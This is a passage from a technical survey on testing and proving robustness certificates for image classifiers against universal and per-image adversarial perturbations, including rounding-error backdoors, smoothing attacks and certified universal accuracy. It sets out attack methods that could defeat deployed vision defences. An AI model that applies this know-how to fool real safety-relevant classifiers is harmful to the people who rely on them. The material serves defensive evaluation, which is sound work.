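3. Compute a universal perturbation on the certified images themselves, and try to change the listed label even where it is wrong.
4. Add the pattern to each image, save the result in the format that the deployed system accepts, and measure the saved image's difference from the original.
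5. List every image whose label changed although the difference was within its certified size. Run each of these again and keep the files.

The second step can expose a false certificate before any attack begins. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) planted backdoors in a handwritten-digit classifier that are triggered by differences in how computers carry out arithmetic. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit. A neuron that computes this sum can make the network give wrong answers in only one of the two formats. One backdoored network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another had 0.11% accuracy on a graphics processor that received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received batches of ten. Each of the ten verifier set-ups they tested missed at least two of the backdoors.

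The fourth step can be checked exactly for 8-bit images. The tester subtracts the original from the saved image using integer pixel values. For a max-pixel budget of 8/255, no value may differ by more than 8. For a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the squared differences may add up to at most 16,256, which is $(0.5 \times 255)^2$ rounded down. Integer arithmetic at this size is exact, so the result can't be disputed over rounding error.

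A per-image attack is better than a universal pattern at finding a single bad certificate, so the tester should run one as well. The universal pattern is useful for quick screening because, once it is computed, checking each certificate of a deterministic classifier takes only one prediction. A tester can therefore check thousands of certificates, then aim per-image attacks at the images where the pattern came closest to changing the label.

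### What a changed prediction can mean

If a certified prediction changes, the proof may still be correct for the network that the certifier analysed, but the deployed system may differ from that network, often in its preprocessing. For example, if the certifier applies a budget of 8/255 after the classifier has divided pixel values by 0.25, the proof covers changes of only 2/255 to the original image.

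Resizing can also enlarge a perturbation. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, gives some neighbouring pixels negative weights. In its standard form, the absolute values of the weights add up to about 1.56 halfway between pixels, so a carefully arranged change of 8/255 in the photograph can become 12.5/255 at the network's input. A proof that covers changes of up to 8/255 at that input does not cover this larger change.

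The verifier may also contain a bug. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, note that Reluplex and MIPVerify had already given occasional wrong results in benchmark studies. The remaining possible cause is rounding. Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, and the verifier may round too.

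To tell these causes apart, the tester can save the exact arrays that the network receives for the original and perturbed images. If the arrays differ by more than the certified size, the preprocessing caused the failure. Otherwise, the tester reruns the network on both arrays in higher precision. If the failure disappears, rounding probably caused it. If not, the problem is probably in the verifier or the proof.

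### Published rounding failures

Jia and Rinard dimmed test images until MIPVerify could only just certify them, to within one ten-millionth in brightness. They then used the verifier to find the image within the perturbation budget that came closest to being misclassified, and changed its pixels at random by tiny amounts, trying to make the real network mislabel it. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets, with five standard ways of computing the network's convolutions. The attack succeeded on 32 of the 64 images with the fastest method, which rounds most coarsely, and on 8 with the most resistant.

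The dimming matters because it puts each image exactly where rounding can change the result. It also shows how conservative bounds help. The linear-bound method CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, so there were no certificates for the dimmed images that rounding could invalidate. CROWN did fail when Jia and Rinard could design the network's weights.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, left the test images unchanged and adjusted the budget instead. For neural networks, they first found a harmful perturbation and then ran the verifier with a budget of exactly that length. The verifier should never certify such a budget, but it often did. Some of these failures may come from error in the perturbation's measured length, which was also rounded. Jin and colleagues checked this for linear classifiers, where the attack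 succeeded on up to 23.24% of images with the ordinary rounded length, but on at most 0.16% with a guaranteed upper bound on the length.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested certificates at budgets a defender would use. The certifier bounds how fast the margin can fall as the image changes, and certifies an image if its margin is larger than this bound times the budget. A formally verified program does the calculation in exact fractions, so rounding occurs only in the network itself. On three normally trained models, a per-image attack found no false certificate for any test image at the standard budgets. Some specially constructed inputs did receive false certificates, but at budgets between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$.

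Murray then tampered with the weights, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. This leaves the exact calculation almost unchanged, but in 32-bit arithmetic the huge intermediate numbers cause large rounding errors. The digit classifier kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but some of those certificates were now false at the standard budget.

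| Study | Certifier and inputs | False certificates found |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard | MIPVerify, dimmed images | 82 of 320 cases |
| Jin and colleagues | Exact solver, ordinary digit network, budget fitted to a known attack | 1,531 of 9,671 |
| Jin and colleagues | β-CROWN, digit network with one hidden unit, budget fitted to a known attack | 53 of 2,078 |
| Murray | Exact fractions, three normal models, standard budgets | 0 |
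| Murray | Same certifier, digit model with altered weights | 24 of 9,549 |
| Murray | Same certifier, CIFAR-10 model with altered weights | 370 (7.9%) |

None of these attacks used a universal perturbation. Universal perturbations are poorly suited to finding rounding failures in a normally trained model, because these failures require the perturbed image to lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, and one perturbation cannot be fitted that closely to many images. So if a universal perturbation breaks certificates on such a model at a standard budget, the cause is more likely to be preprocessing or a bug than rounding.

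### A universal perturbation that broke 500 certificates

Universal perturbations do appear in one rounding attack, which targets randomised smoothing. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, base it on the fact that adding noise to a pixel value loses some of its last digits. The remaining digits depend on the original value, so they can show whether a noisy value could have come from a particular original. Subtracting that original from the noisy value and adding it back usually returns the same noisy value if it could have, and often a slightly different one if it could not. A base classifier can therefore recognise noisy copies of images it has memorised, although smoothing theory assumes that noise makes nearby images hard to tell apart.

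One such classifier stores the labels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 500 from each of two groups of classes. If it recognises a noisy copy of one of these images, it returns the stored label. Otherwise it chooses a group based only on the first pixel value, picking the second group if the value is above 127/255. With noise of strength 1, the standard procedure certified a Euclidean radius of 3 on all 1,000 images, each with 99.9% confidence.

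The attack adds 240/255 to the first pixel value and subtracts 1/255 from every other value. Its length is about 0.97, less than a third of the certified radius. The small changes prevent the classifier from recognizing the image, and the large one then determines the label, which changes the prediction for all 500 images in the first group. For the second group, the attacker subtracts 240/255 from the first value instead. Voráček and Hein call both patterns universal, but a single pattern added to all the images breaks 500 of the 1,000 certificates, compared with about one expected by chance.

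This seems to be the only published case in which a universal perturbation broke per-image certificates, and the classifier was designed to fail. No normally trained classifier appears to have had its certificates broken this way, but that is only weakly reassuring because hardly anyone has published such a test. Zeng and colleagues used their three universal attacks, described earlier, to check a bound on accuracy, not individual certificates.

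As a remedy, Voráček and Hein round the noisy image to whole pixel steps and draw these rounded values directly from random integers, which takes almost no extra time. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with noise of strength 0.25, this method certified 60.0% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the usual method. On the memorising classifier, the new certificates no longer cover the harmful patterns.

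They also warn that a company could attach the memorising classifier to a normal one and use it only for inputs near a known test set. The combined system would have large certified radii on that set and behave normally elsewhere. A tester should therefore certify some new images and compare their radii with the published ones.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier

A smoothing certificate covers the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not the base classifier. A pattern that fools the base classifier on noise-free images therefore does not refute the certificate, and it may have no effect on the vote. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, typically changes a pixel by about 64/255, which can mask a fine pattern that changes it by only a few 255ths.

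The attack has to lower the vote itself. With $p_k$ for the base classifier's probability of class $k$, and $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_m$ for random draws of the noise, the tester can approximate the vote by

$$\bar p_k(x+\delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_k(x+\delta+\eta_j)$$

and raise the capped loss $-\log \bar p_c$, where $c$ is the certified label, averaged over a batch of images. Taking the logarithm after the average keeps a few copies with extremely confident errors from dominating the gradient.

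Each image has its own certified radius, and a pattern tests only the certificates whose radius is at least the pattern's length. In one of Voráček and Hein's experiments, with noise of strength 0.5, 61.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images had a certified radius of at least 0.25, 50.2% had one of at least 0.5, and 17.4% had one of at least 1.5. A pattern of length 0.5 would test about 251 certificates. One of length 1.5 would test only 87, but it would test them much harder. The tester should therefore compute a separate pattern for each of several lengths.

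On ImageNet, such budgets allow only very small universal perturbations. A pattern of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by a third of one pixel step. If the system accepts only 8-bit images, the pattern can change at most 16,256 of the 150,528 values, by one step each. Universal attacks on ImageNet usually change every value by up to ten steps. If a universal pattern breaks no smoothing certificate on ImageNet, the small budget is therefore enough to explain the result.

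### Counting votes and abstentions

The smoothed classifier's true prediction depends on exact probabilities, but any test can only estimate them from a finite number of noisy copies. Suppose there are two classes, and the certified label still has a probability of 52% after the perturbation. A vote among 100 copies will give the wrong label about three times in ten, even though the certificate is correct.

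Jin and colleagues report attack success of up to 21.11% against smoothing. With the same noise, the rate fell to 4.79% when they used 10,000 noisy copies of each image instead of 100. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack and object that it counts a simple majority as success. The attack also tries up to 1,000 candidate perturbations for each image, so one may succeed by chance when the vote is close.

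A tester can avoid both problems by fixing the pattern first and then confirming each changed label with fresh noise. If one wrong label has a true probability above 50%, the certificate has failed. With $n$ fresh copies and a chance $\alpha$ of wrongly confirming a failure, it is enough that the wrong label's share of the votes exceeds

$$\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 copies and $\alpha=0.001$, this means 5,186 votes. If the tester checks thousands of images, $\alpha$ should be much smaller, because false confirmations add up. With $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the requirement rises to 5,263 votes.

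The classifier of Cohen and colleagues may abstain on a perturbed image. An abstention does not refute the certificate, because the certified label may still lead by a small margin, as the theory allows near the edge of the radius. But it counts as a failure to give the right label in the deployed system's accuracy. For the certified images, the tester should report the numbers of unchanged labels, abstentions and confirmed changes.

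A deployed classifier may use far fewer noisy copies of each image than the 100,000 behind a typical certificate. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) found a major mismatch between the settings that give high certified robustness and those that defeat practical attacks while preserving accuracy. A test of the deployed system should therefore use the system's real settings, while testing the certificates requires enough copies to make the result of each vote reliable.

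### How many false certificates chance allows

Suppose a certifier runs on 10,000 images, certifies all of them, and has an error probability of at most 0.1% on each. The expected number of false certificates is then at most $10{,}000\times0.001=10$. If it ran on 15,000 images and certified 10,000 of them, the bound would be 15, because the error probability applies to every image it runs on.

A universal perturbation should break fewer than ten certificates, because a certificate that rests on an overestimated probability can still be correct about the label. Even when some perturbation would change the label, the universal one may not. Ten confirmed failures are therefore a reason to suspect the robustness claim, but they don't refute it.

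Suppose the pattern leaves 9,650 labels unchanged, causes 320 abstentions and appears to change 30 labels, and retesting with fresh noise confirms 12 of those changes. If the certificates are independent and each has the full 0.1% chance of being false, the chance of 12 or more false certificates is about 30%, so this result does not contradict the claim. The chance of 20 or more is below 0.4%, so finding that many would be strong evidence against the claim.

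This calculation fails if the certifier used the same random noise for every image. Voráček and Hein recommend doing so for their corrected method because it reduces the time per ImageNet image from 129 seconds to less than nine. Each certificate's individual guarantee still holds, but one unlucky set of noise can produce many false certificates. The expected number is still at most ten, but the only general bound on the chance of at least $k$ false certificates is $10/k$, so the tester would need 200 failures to reject the same claim at the 5% level. Before judging a count, the tester should find out how the certifier drew the noise, or rerun the certification with fresh noise for the images that failed.

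### Valid certificates on wrong labels

A certificate guarantees that an image's label will not change within a stated radius, but that label may be wrong. The Shadow Attack, introduced in *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020), perturbs an image far beyond its certified radius so that the classifier gives it a wrong label and certifies that label.

The attack has no fixed budget. It maximises

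$$L(x+\delta)-\lambda_c\,C(\delta)-\lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta)-\lambda_s\,D(\delta)$$

where $L$ rewards a confident wrong label. The penalty $C$ limits the overall colour shift, $TV$ keeps neighbouring pixels of the perturbation similar, and $D$ keeps the changes to red, green and blue alike. The result resembles a soft shadow, large in Euclidean length but hard to notice. Against smoothing, Ghiasi and colleagues average the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image. They compare this to computing a universal perturbation, but all the copies come from one image, so the attack is per-image.

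On CIFAR-10 with noise of strength 0.5, the wrongly labelled attacked images had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images generally have a larger mean radius, but their ImageNet results are mixed. With the same noise on ImageNet, the mean was 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for natural ones. They tried only ten target classes on ImageNet, which may have weakened the attack.

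CROWN-IBP, which trains networks with interval and linear bounds, was also attacked. On average across eight large CIFAR-10 models certified at 8/255, 28.8% of natural images received a correct, certified label, and 32.7% of attacked images received a wrong, certified label. For these models, a certificate is therefore not evidence that a label is correct if an attacker may have chosen the image.

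*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces GhostCert, an attack that uses smaller perturbations than the Shadow Attack. GhostCert changes only the regions of an image that matter most to the classifier, following the outlines of objects. In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert produced a wrong label with a radius of 1.23 using a perturbation of length 4, while the Shadow Attack needed a length of 13.28 for a radius of 1.14.

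Vo and colleagues also attacked DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. With noise of strength 0.25, GhostCert changed the label of 30% to 100% of the images, depending on the budget, and the Shadow Attack changed 30% to 65%. These rates count wrong labels, and the paper reports the radii separately. In their targeted attacks on a single smoothed network, they count abstentions as denial of service. With noise of strength 0.5 and a budget of 2, GhostCert made the network abstain on 84% of images.

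Both papers state that the certificates remain correct. Like the other attack, GhostCert computes a new perturbation for each image, so neither paper tests universal patterns. A tester could combine the papers' attack objective with a universal attack to see whether one pattern produces certified errors on many images. If one did, that would be a serious warning to anyone who trusts certified labels, but it would not by itself refute a certificate.

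If an image and its perturbed copy have certificates for different labels, at least one certificate is false when the certified regions overlap. Suppose the original image has a certified radius $R$, the perturbed image has a certified radius $R'$, and the perturbation has length $d$. If $d<R+R'$, some image lies within both radii and would need two labels. In the GhostCert example, $R+R'$ is 1.63 and $d$ is 4, so both certificates can be true. With deterministic certificates at 8/255 in the max-pixel norm, a tester can use this check with universal patterns of up to 16/255, provided that the certifier also certifies the wrong label at 8/255.

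### Certified defences against patches

A patch attack replaces a small area of the image with arbitrary pixels. A universal patch is a natural test because an attacker can print one patch and place it in many scenes. A certified patch defence guarantees the prediction for any patch up to a stated size, regardless of its content or position.

One way to obtain such a guarantee is to classify narrow strips of the image separately and take a vote. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so starting a four-column strip at each column, wrapping around the edge, gives 32 votes. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most $5+4-1=8$ strips. In the worst case, all eight votes move from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. A result of 25 votes to 7 is therefore certified, since the worst outcome is 17 to 15, but a result of 23 to 9 is not, since it could become 15 to 17.

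The tester optimises one 5 × 5 patch on the certified images and tries it at all 784 positions. Some runs should start from a crop of a real image, as in the experiment by Metzen and colleagues described earlier. If the patch changes the classifier's label for any certified image at any position, the guarantee is false.

Checking the individual votes is more sensitive than checking only the final label. If a patch changes more than eight votes, there is an error even if the majority holds. Resizing the image before cutting it into strips could cause this. If interpolation spreads the patch by one pixel on each side, the patch becomes seven pixels wide and touches ten strips, which can turn a certified result of 25 to 7 into 15 to 17.

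## Proving a lower bound on accuracy under any universal perturbation

Certified universal accuracy is a proven minimum for the share of a set of images that the classifier labels correctly when an attacker adds any single pattern within the budget to all of them. Per-image certificates also give a valid lower bound on accuracy under universal attack, but it is often lower than necessary because they also rule out perturbations that would harm only one image.

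To compute this minimum, Zeng and colleagues first bound each image's margin from below by a linear function of the shared pattern. They then search all allowed patterns for the one that leaves the fewest images provably correct.

### Linear bounds that share one pattern

Let $m_{ij}(\delta)$ be the score of the correct class of image $i$ minus the score of a wrong class $j$, after the attacker adds the pattern $\delta$. The prediction is correct if this margin is positive for every wrong class. A linear-bound method of the same kind as CROWN produces a vector $a_{ij}$ and a number $b_{ij}$ such that

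$$m_{ij}(\delta)\ \ge\ a_{ij}^\top\delta+b_{ij}\qquad\text{for every }\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

A per-image certifier replaces the right-hand side with its lowest value, $b_{ij}-\varepsilon\lVert a_{ij}\rVert_1$, and certifies the image if the result is positive for every wrong class. The pattern that gives this lowest value can differ between images. Zeng and colleagues skip this step and keep the pattern $\delta$ as a variable. They treat each image as fixed and $\delta$ as the network's input, so the bounds for all images are in terms of the same $\delta$.

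A small example shows what this gains. Suppose there are two classes, the pattern has only two values, each may change by at most 8 steps, and the following bounds on the margins of images A and B are exact:

$$m_A=10+\delta_1+\delta_2\qquad\qquad m_B=10-\delta_1-\tfrac12\delta_2$$

Setting both values to −8 brings A's margin down to −6, and setting both to +8 brings B's down to −2. An attacker can therefore get either image misclassified separately, and a per-image certifier reports a certified accuracy of 0%. But the two margins add up to $20+\tfrac12\delta_2$, which is never below 16, so they cannot both be negative. Every allowed pattern therefore leaves at least one image correctly classified, and the certified universal accuracy is 50%.

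### The integer program

With many images and classes, the search for the worst pattern becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. In a slightly simplified form with the same minimum, the program for $n$ images is

$$\min_{\delta,\,q,\,s}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n q_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad \sum_{j\ne y_i}s_{ij}=1-q_i,\qquad a_{ij}^\top\delta+b_{ij}\le\tau(1-s_{ij})$$

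where every $q_i$ and $s_{ij}$ is 0 or 1. The variable $q_i$ is 1 if image $i$ counts as provably correct and 0 if it does not. To set $q_i$ to 0, the solver has to pick a wrong class $j$ by setting $s_{ij}=1$. The last constraint then forces the bound on that margin to zero or below. For the other classes the constraint has no effect, because $\tau$ is a constant larger than any value the bounds can take. The solver wants as many zeros as possible, but a single $\delta$ has to justify all of them.

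With ten classes, the program has ten whole-number variables per image, or 1,000 for 100 images, regardless of the network's size. An exact description of the network would need up to one such variable per ReLU unit per image, or up to 500,000 for 5,000 units and 100 images. The smaller program is manageable because the linear bounds have already simplified the network. These bounds are also the program's only source of error, since the solver finds the true minimum given the bounds.

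If the solver runs out of time, it returns the best pattern found so far and a proved limit on how much better any pattern could be. Only the limit is a valid certificate, because the best pattern found may leave 70% of images provably correct while an undiscovered one leaves 60%.

### Gains over per-image certification

Zeng and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The table shows some of their results, each averaged over three random draws of 100 images.

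| Network and training | Budget | Per-image bound | Universal bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Conv-small, ordinary | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| Digits, Conv-4-layer, ordinary | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| Digits, Conv-4-layer, PGD at 32/255 | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| Digits, Conv-big, ordinary | 4/255 | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| Digits, Conv-big, ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B, PGD at 8/255 | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
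| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B, PGD at 8/255 | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

The gain reaches 12.7 percentage points and is largest when the per-image bound is in the middle of the range. If nearly every image already has its own certificate, there is little left to gain. If the linear bounds are very loose, a single pattern can push all of them below zero, so accounting for the shared perturbation does not help either. The bounds tend to get looser as networks get larger. Conv-big, the largest of the five networks tested, has about two million parameters, going by its listed layers. Zeng and colleagues describe ImageNet models as an unsolved challenge.

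The bound covers every pattern within the budget, including ones that no attack algorithm would search for. Zeng and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which a fifth of the images carried a faint pattern of size 5/255, so that the pattern later triggered a label of the attacker's choice. The classifier's certified universal accuracy dropped sharply before the budget reached 5/255, compared with that of the same network trained on clean data. The bound did not reveal a trigger that changed pixels by the full 255/255, because the bound is useless for any network at that size.

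### From a sample to all images

The integer program proves something about the images it receives. A defender usually wants to make a claim about new images as well. Zeng and colleagues show that if the sample is random, the accuracy on the whole population under any pattern within the budget is at least the certified figure minus $t$, with confidence $1-\xi$, where $t$ solves

$$(1+4t)\ln(1+4t)-4t=\frac4n\ln\frac1\xi$$

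At 90% confidence, $t$ is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images, 3.5 for 1,000 and 1.1 for 10,000.

One sample is enough to bound accuracy under all of the infinitely many patterns, because the bound only has to hold for the pattern $\delta^*$ with the lowest accuracy on the whole population. This pattern is unknown, but it does not depend on the sample, so accuracy under $\delta^*$ on a random sample is unlikely to exceed its population accuracy by more than $t$. The certified figure is a lower bound on sample accuracy under every pattern, including $\delta^*$. Subtracting $t$ from it therefore gives a figure that is probably below the population accuracy under $\delta^*$, and hence under every other pattern.

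The same argument works with tighter sampling bounds. Hoeffding's inequality gives $t=\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)/(2n)}$, which is 10.7 points for 100 images. An exact binomial bound is much tighter at high accuracies. If the program certifies 95 of 100 images, Zeng and colleagues' formula gives a lower bound of 83.5% for the population, and the exact binomial method gives about 91%.

More images also tend to raise the certified accuracy, because one pattern cannot be tailored to 1,000 images as closely as to 100. On the Conv-4-layer digit network at 6/255, Zeng and colleagues certified an average of 78.7% with samples of 100 images. With 1,000 images they obtained a population bound of 84.73%, which means the program certified about 88% of the sample.

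### Choosing the bounds for several images together

The method of Zeng and colleagues computes linear bounds with a standard tool that handles each image separately, and it accounts for the shared pattern only in the last step. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, present RACoon, a verifier that also accounts for the sharing when it computes the bounds.

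There is room for choice in these bounds. When the input $x$ of a ReLU unit can be either positive or negative, any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies on or below the unit's output. Each choice of $\alpha$ leads to a different but valid linear bound on the margin. A per-image verifier picks the values that are best for one image in isolation. RACoon picks them for a small set of images at once. Leaving out the index for the wrong class, it gives each image a weight $\lambda_i\ge0$, with all weights adding up to 1, and maximises

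$$G=\sum_i\lambda_i\,b_i(\alpha_i)-\varepsilon\,\Big\lVert\sum_i\lambda_i\,a_i(\alpha_i)\Big\rVert_1$$

$G$ is the lowest value that the weighted average of the bounds can take under any shared pattern. If it is positive, every shared pattern leaves at least one image in the set correctly classified. In the two-image example, equal weights give $10-8\times(0+0.25)=8$, which proves that no pattern causes both images to be misclassified. Putting all the weight on image A gives $10-8\times2=-6$, which proves nothing. Equal weights work because the two margins have opposite slopes along $\delta_1$, which cancel inside the norm. RACoon adjusts $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ together to search for bounds whose slopes cancel. Any values it reaches give a valid lower bound, so the optimiser does not have to find the best ones.

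The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of images, so RACoon first sets aside all images that have per-image certificates, since these survive every pattern. It then takes the six remaining images that came closest to a certificate and refines the bounds for every set of up to four of them, 56 sets in total. An integer program like the one above then uses all the resulting bounds.

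The table shows certified universal accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten random draws of ten images. The "Refined separately" column uses the best $\alpha$ for each image individually, followed by the integer program. DiffAI is a certified training method similar to interval bound propagation (IBP).

| Training and parameters | Budget | Per-image bound | Zeng and colleagues | Refined separately | RACoon |
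|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 60,000 | 6/255 | 17% | 17% | 29% | 39% |
| IBP, 2.2 million | 3/255 | 46% | 50% | 63% | 71% |
| DiffAI, 80,000 | 8/255 | 16% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| PGD, 80,000 | 3/255 | 21% | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| DiffAI, 2.5 million | 3/255 | 17% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

RACoon's largest improvement over the earlier method is 22 points, on the smallest IBP network. Twelve of those points come from better bounds for each image separately and ten from refining the bounds jointly. On the largest network, joint refinement adds nothing. A certificate can still depend heavily on the verifier, since the bound for the smallest network rose from 17% to 39% although the network did not change.

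RACoon takes less than 12 seconds to verify ten CIFAR-10 images on any of the networks tested. Such small samples are enough to compare verifiers but are weak evidence of accuracy on new images. For an ordinarily trained digit network, Banerjee and Singh certified 54% accuracy on samples of 20, which implies a lower bound of only 26.5% on population accuracy at 90% confidence.

### Splitting the problem into cases

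Linear bounds lose precision only at ReLU units whose input can have either sign. A verifier can remove this loss by treating the two signs as separate cases, because the unit is exactly linear in each. If the proof succeeds in both cases, it holds overall. The best per-image verifiers already use this method, called branch and bound. Each split can double the number of cases, so the verifier has to choose carefully which units to split and use linear bounds for the rest.

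*Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, by Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, applied branch and bound to universal perturbations later in 2024. Its verifier, RABBit, splits units in two ways. The first splits them jointly across all images in a set and repeats RACoon's joint refinement in every resulting case, which gives the tightest bound per case. The second refines jointly only once, at the start, and then splits each image's units separately.

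Separate splitting explores many more cases per image than joint splitting. If there is time for $m$ cases and the set has $n$ images, joint splitting covers about $m^{1/n}$ cases per image and separate splitting covers $m/n$. With 10,000 cases and four images, joint splitting covers 10 per image and separate splitting covers 2,500. RABBit runs both and passes the results to a final integer program. Suresh and colleagues report that the combination is more precise than either way of splitting alone, and substantially more precise than RACoon.

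*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier that runs the network on two inputs and splits on whether a unit's value is larger in the first run or the second. In a tiny example network, splitting an ordinary unit showed that the two outputs differ by between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the difference between a unit's two values narrowed this to between −0.067 and 0.15. On 817 verification problems, including some on digit, CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, SABRE solved more than methods that split ordinary units, and was faster.

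However, a defender cannot use SABRE's results as evidence of robustness to universal perturbations. SABRE verifies global robustness, meaning that any two inputs within a small distance of each other produce similar outputs. In a universal attack, the two runs use different pictures with the same pattern added, so the difference between the inputs is fixed but usually large. It is unclear whether splitting on differences would help as much in that case.

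### Why certifiers use groups of five images

The integer program gets slower as the number of images grows. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Banerjee and Singh measured 3.5 seconds for the method of Zeng and colleagues with ten images and 92 seconds with 25. A single program for all 10,000 test images is infeasible, so *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* divides the test set into groups of five, uses RACoon to find a lower bound for each group, and reports the average.

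This average is a valid bound for the whole test set. With $C_g(\delta)$ for the number of images in group $g$ that the classifier gets right under $\delta$, and $M$ for the number of images in total,

$$\frac1M\sum_g\min_\delta C_g(\delta)\ \le\ \min_\delta\frac1M\sum_g C_g(\delta)$$

The left-hand side allows the attacker a different pattern for each group, which can only help the attack. As in shared adversarial training, smaller groups bring the bound closer to the per-image figure, so with groups of five the attacker still has much more freedom than a single universal pattern would allow. Figures from groups of five and groups of ten are not directly comparable, even for the same network and verifier.

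The population bound also applies to the average, with all 10,000 images as the sample. A defender who certifies 39.88% of the CIFAR-10 test set this way can claim at least 38.8% for new images of the same kind, at 90% confidence, provided that the test images were not used to choose the network.

Groups also make the certificate easier to test. If it guarantees that at least three of the five images in a group will still be classified correctly, a tester can refute it by finding a perturbation that leaves only two correct. The tester may compute a separate perturbation for each group. A defender should therefore publish the groups and the number certified in each, along with the average.

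### Training for a universal certificate

*Cross-Input Certified Training* also introduces CITRUS, a training method designed for high certified universal accuracy. For each image in a batch of five, it uses PGD to compute a harmful perturbation. It then adds to each image the perturbations computed for the other four, draws a small box around each result, and uses interval bounds to reduce the worst loss within the box.

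CITRUS never trains the network on an image with that image's own perturbation. A perturbation that harms only one image barely lowers accuracy under a universal attack, and resisting it uses up much of the network's capacity. Including each image's own perturbation in training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.12% to 50.24% and raised certified universal accuracy only from 39.88% to 40.06%.

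The table gives the published results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SABR and TAPS are two other certified training methods that use interval bounds more sparingly than IBP does.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified universal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial training | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Class-wise universal adversarial training | 94.91% | 1.51% |
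| IBP | 48.94% | 39.05% |
| SABR | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| TAPS | 52.82% | 40.90% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

At this budget, CITRUS has about ten points more clean accuracy than other certified methods, but slightly lower certified universal accuracy than SABR and TAPS. At 2/255 it leads on both measures, with 83.45% clean and 66.98% certified accuracy, against 79.76% and 66.62% for TAPS. In the comparison with universal adversarial training, the paper's introduction gives 35.62% for CITRUS instead of 39.88%. This is probably a slip, because the results list 35.62% as its clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

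The top three rows need more caution because the two accuracies in each row may come from different networks. The paper uses a seven-layer convolutional network unless it indicates otherwise, and it does not identify the adversarially trained networks it certified. The clean accuracy of 87.25% for PGD training exactly matches the figure Shafahi and colleagues reported for a much deeper wide residual network. The other two clean accuracies also look like figures from earlier papers. If the researchers retrained the seven-layer network with these methods and certified the result, its clean accuracy was probably lower than the table suggests. If they certified the original residual networks, the low bounds may partly reflect how hard deep networks are to certify. Before quoting "94.28% clean, 0.87% certified" as a description of one model, a reader would need to confirm that both figures come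 from the same network.

### A bound of zero on very different networks

Either way, 0.87% means only that the verifier could not rule out a universal perturbation that breaks the other 99% of images. A comparison of defences by Zeng and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that such bounds can be far too low. They trained the same small residual network in six ways, certified each version and attacked it with three universal attacks. The table gives the certified universal accuracy and the lowest accuracy under the three attacks, at two budgets.

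| Training | Certified, 16/255 | Attacked, 16/255 | Certified, 80/255 | Attacked, 80/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 98.6% | 0% | 26.5% |
| One-step adversarial | 27.3% | 98.9% | 0% | 79.2% |
| PGD adversarial | 30.7% | 98.8% | 0% | 95.1% |
| Universal, one-step | 24.0% | 98.8% | 0% | 96.7% |
| Universal, PGD | 29.0% | 98.9% | 0% | 97.5% |
| IBP | 95.7% | 98.6% | 40.7% | 94.8% |

At 80/255, the ordinary network and the one with PGD-based universal training both have a bound of zero, but the attacks reduce the first network's accuracy to 26.5% and the second's only to 97.5%. A network with a bound of zero may therefore still withstand these attacks. The bound also doesn't predict how the best networks rank under attack. IBP has by far the highest bound at 80/255, but its accuracy under attack is lower than that of both universally trained networks, partly because its clean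 accuracy is only 96%.

Zeng and colleagues use certified accuracy to compare defences. They find it surprising that universal training gives smaller bounds on accuracy than per-image training at 16/255. The differences are 3.3 and 1.7 points, which three runs cannot establish when the bounds for the two per-image methods have standard deviations of 5.9 and 6.3 points across runs. They also write that universal training achieves the higher bound at the larger budget of 80/255, but their figures for that budget are zero for both kinds of training.

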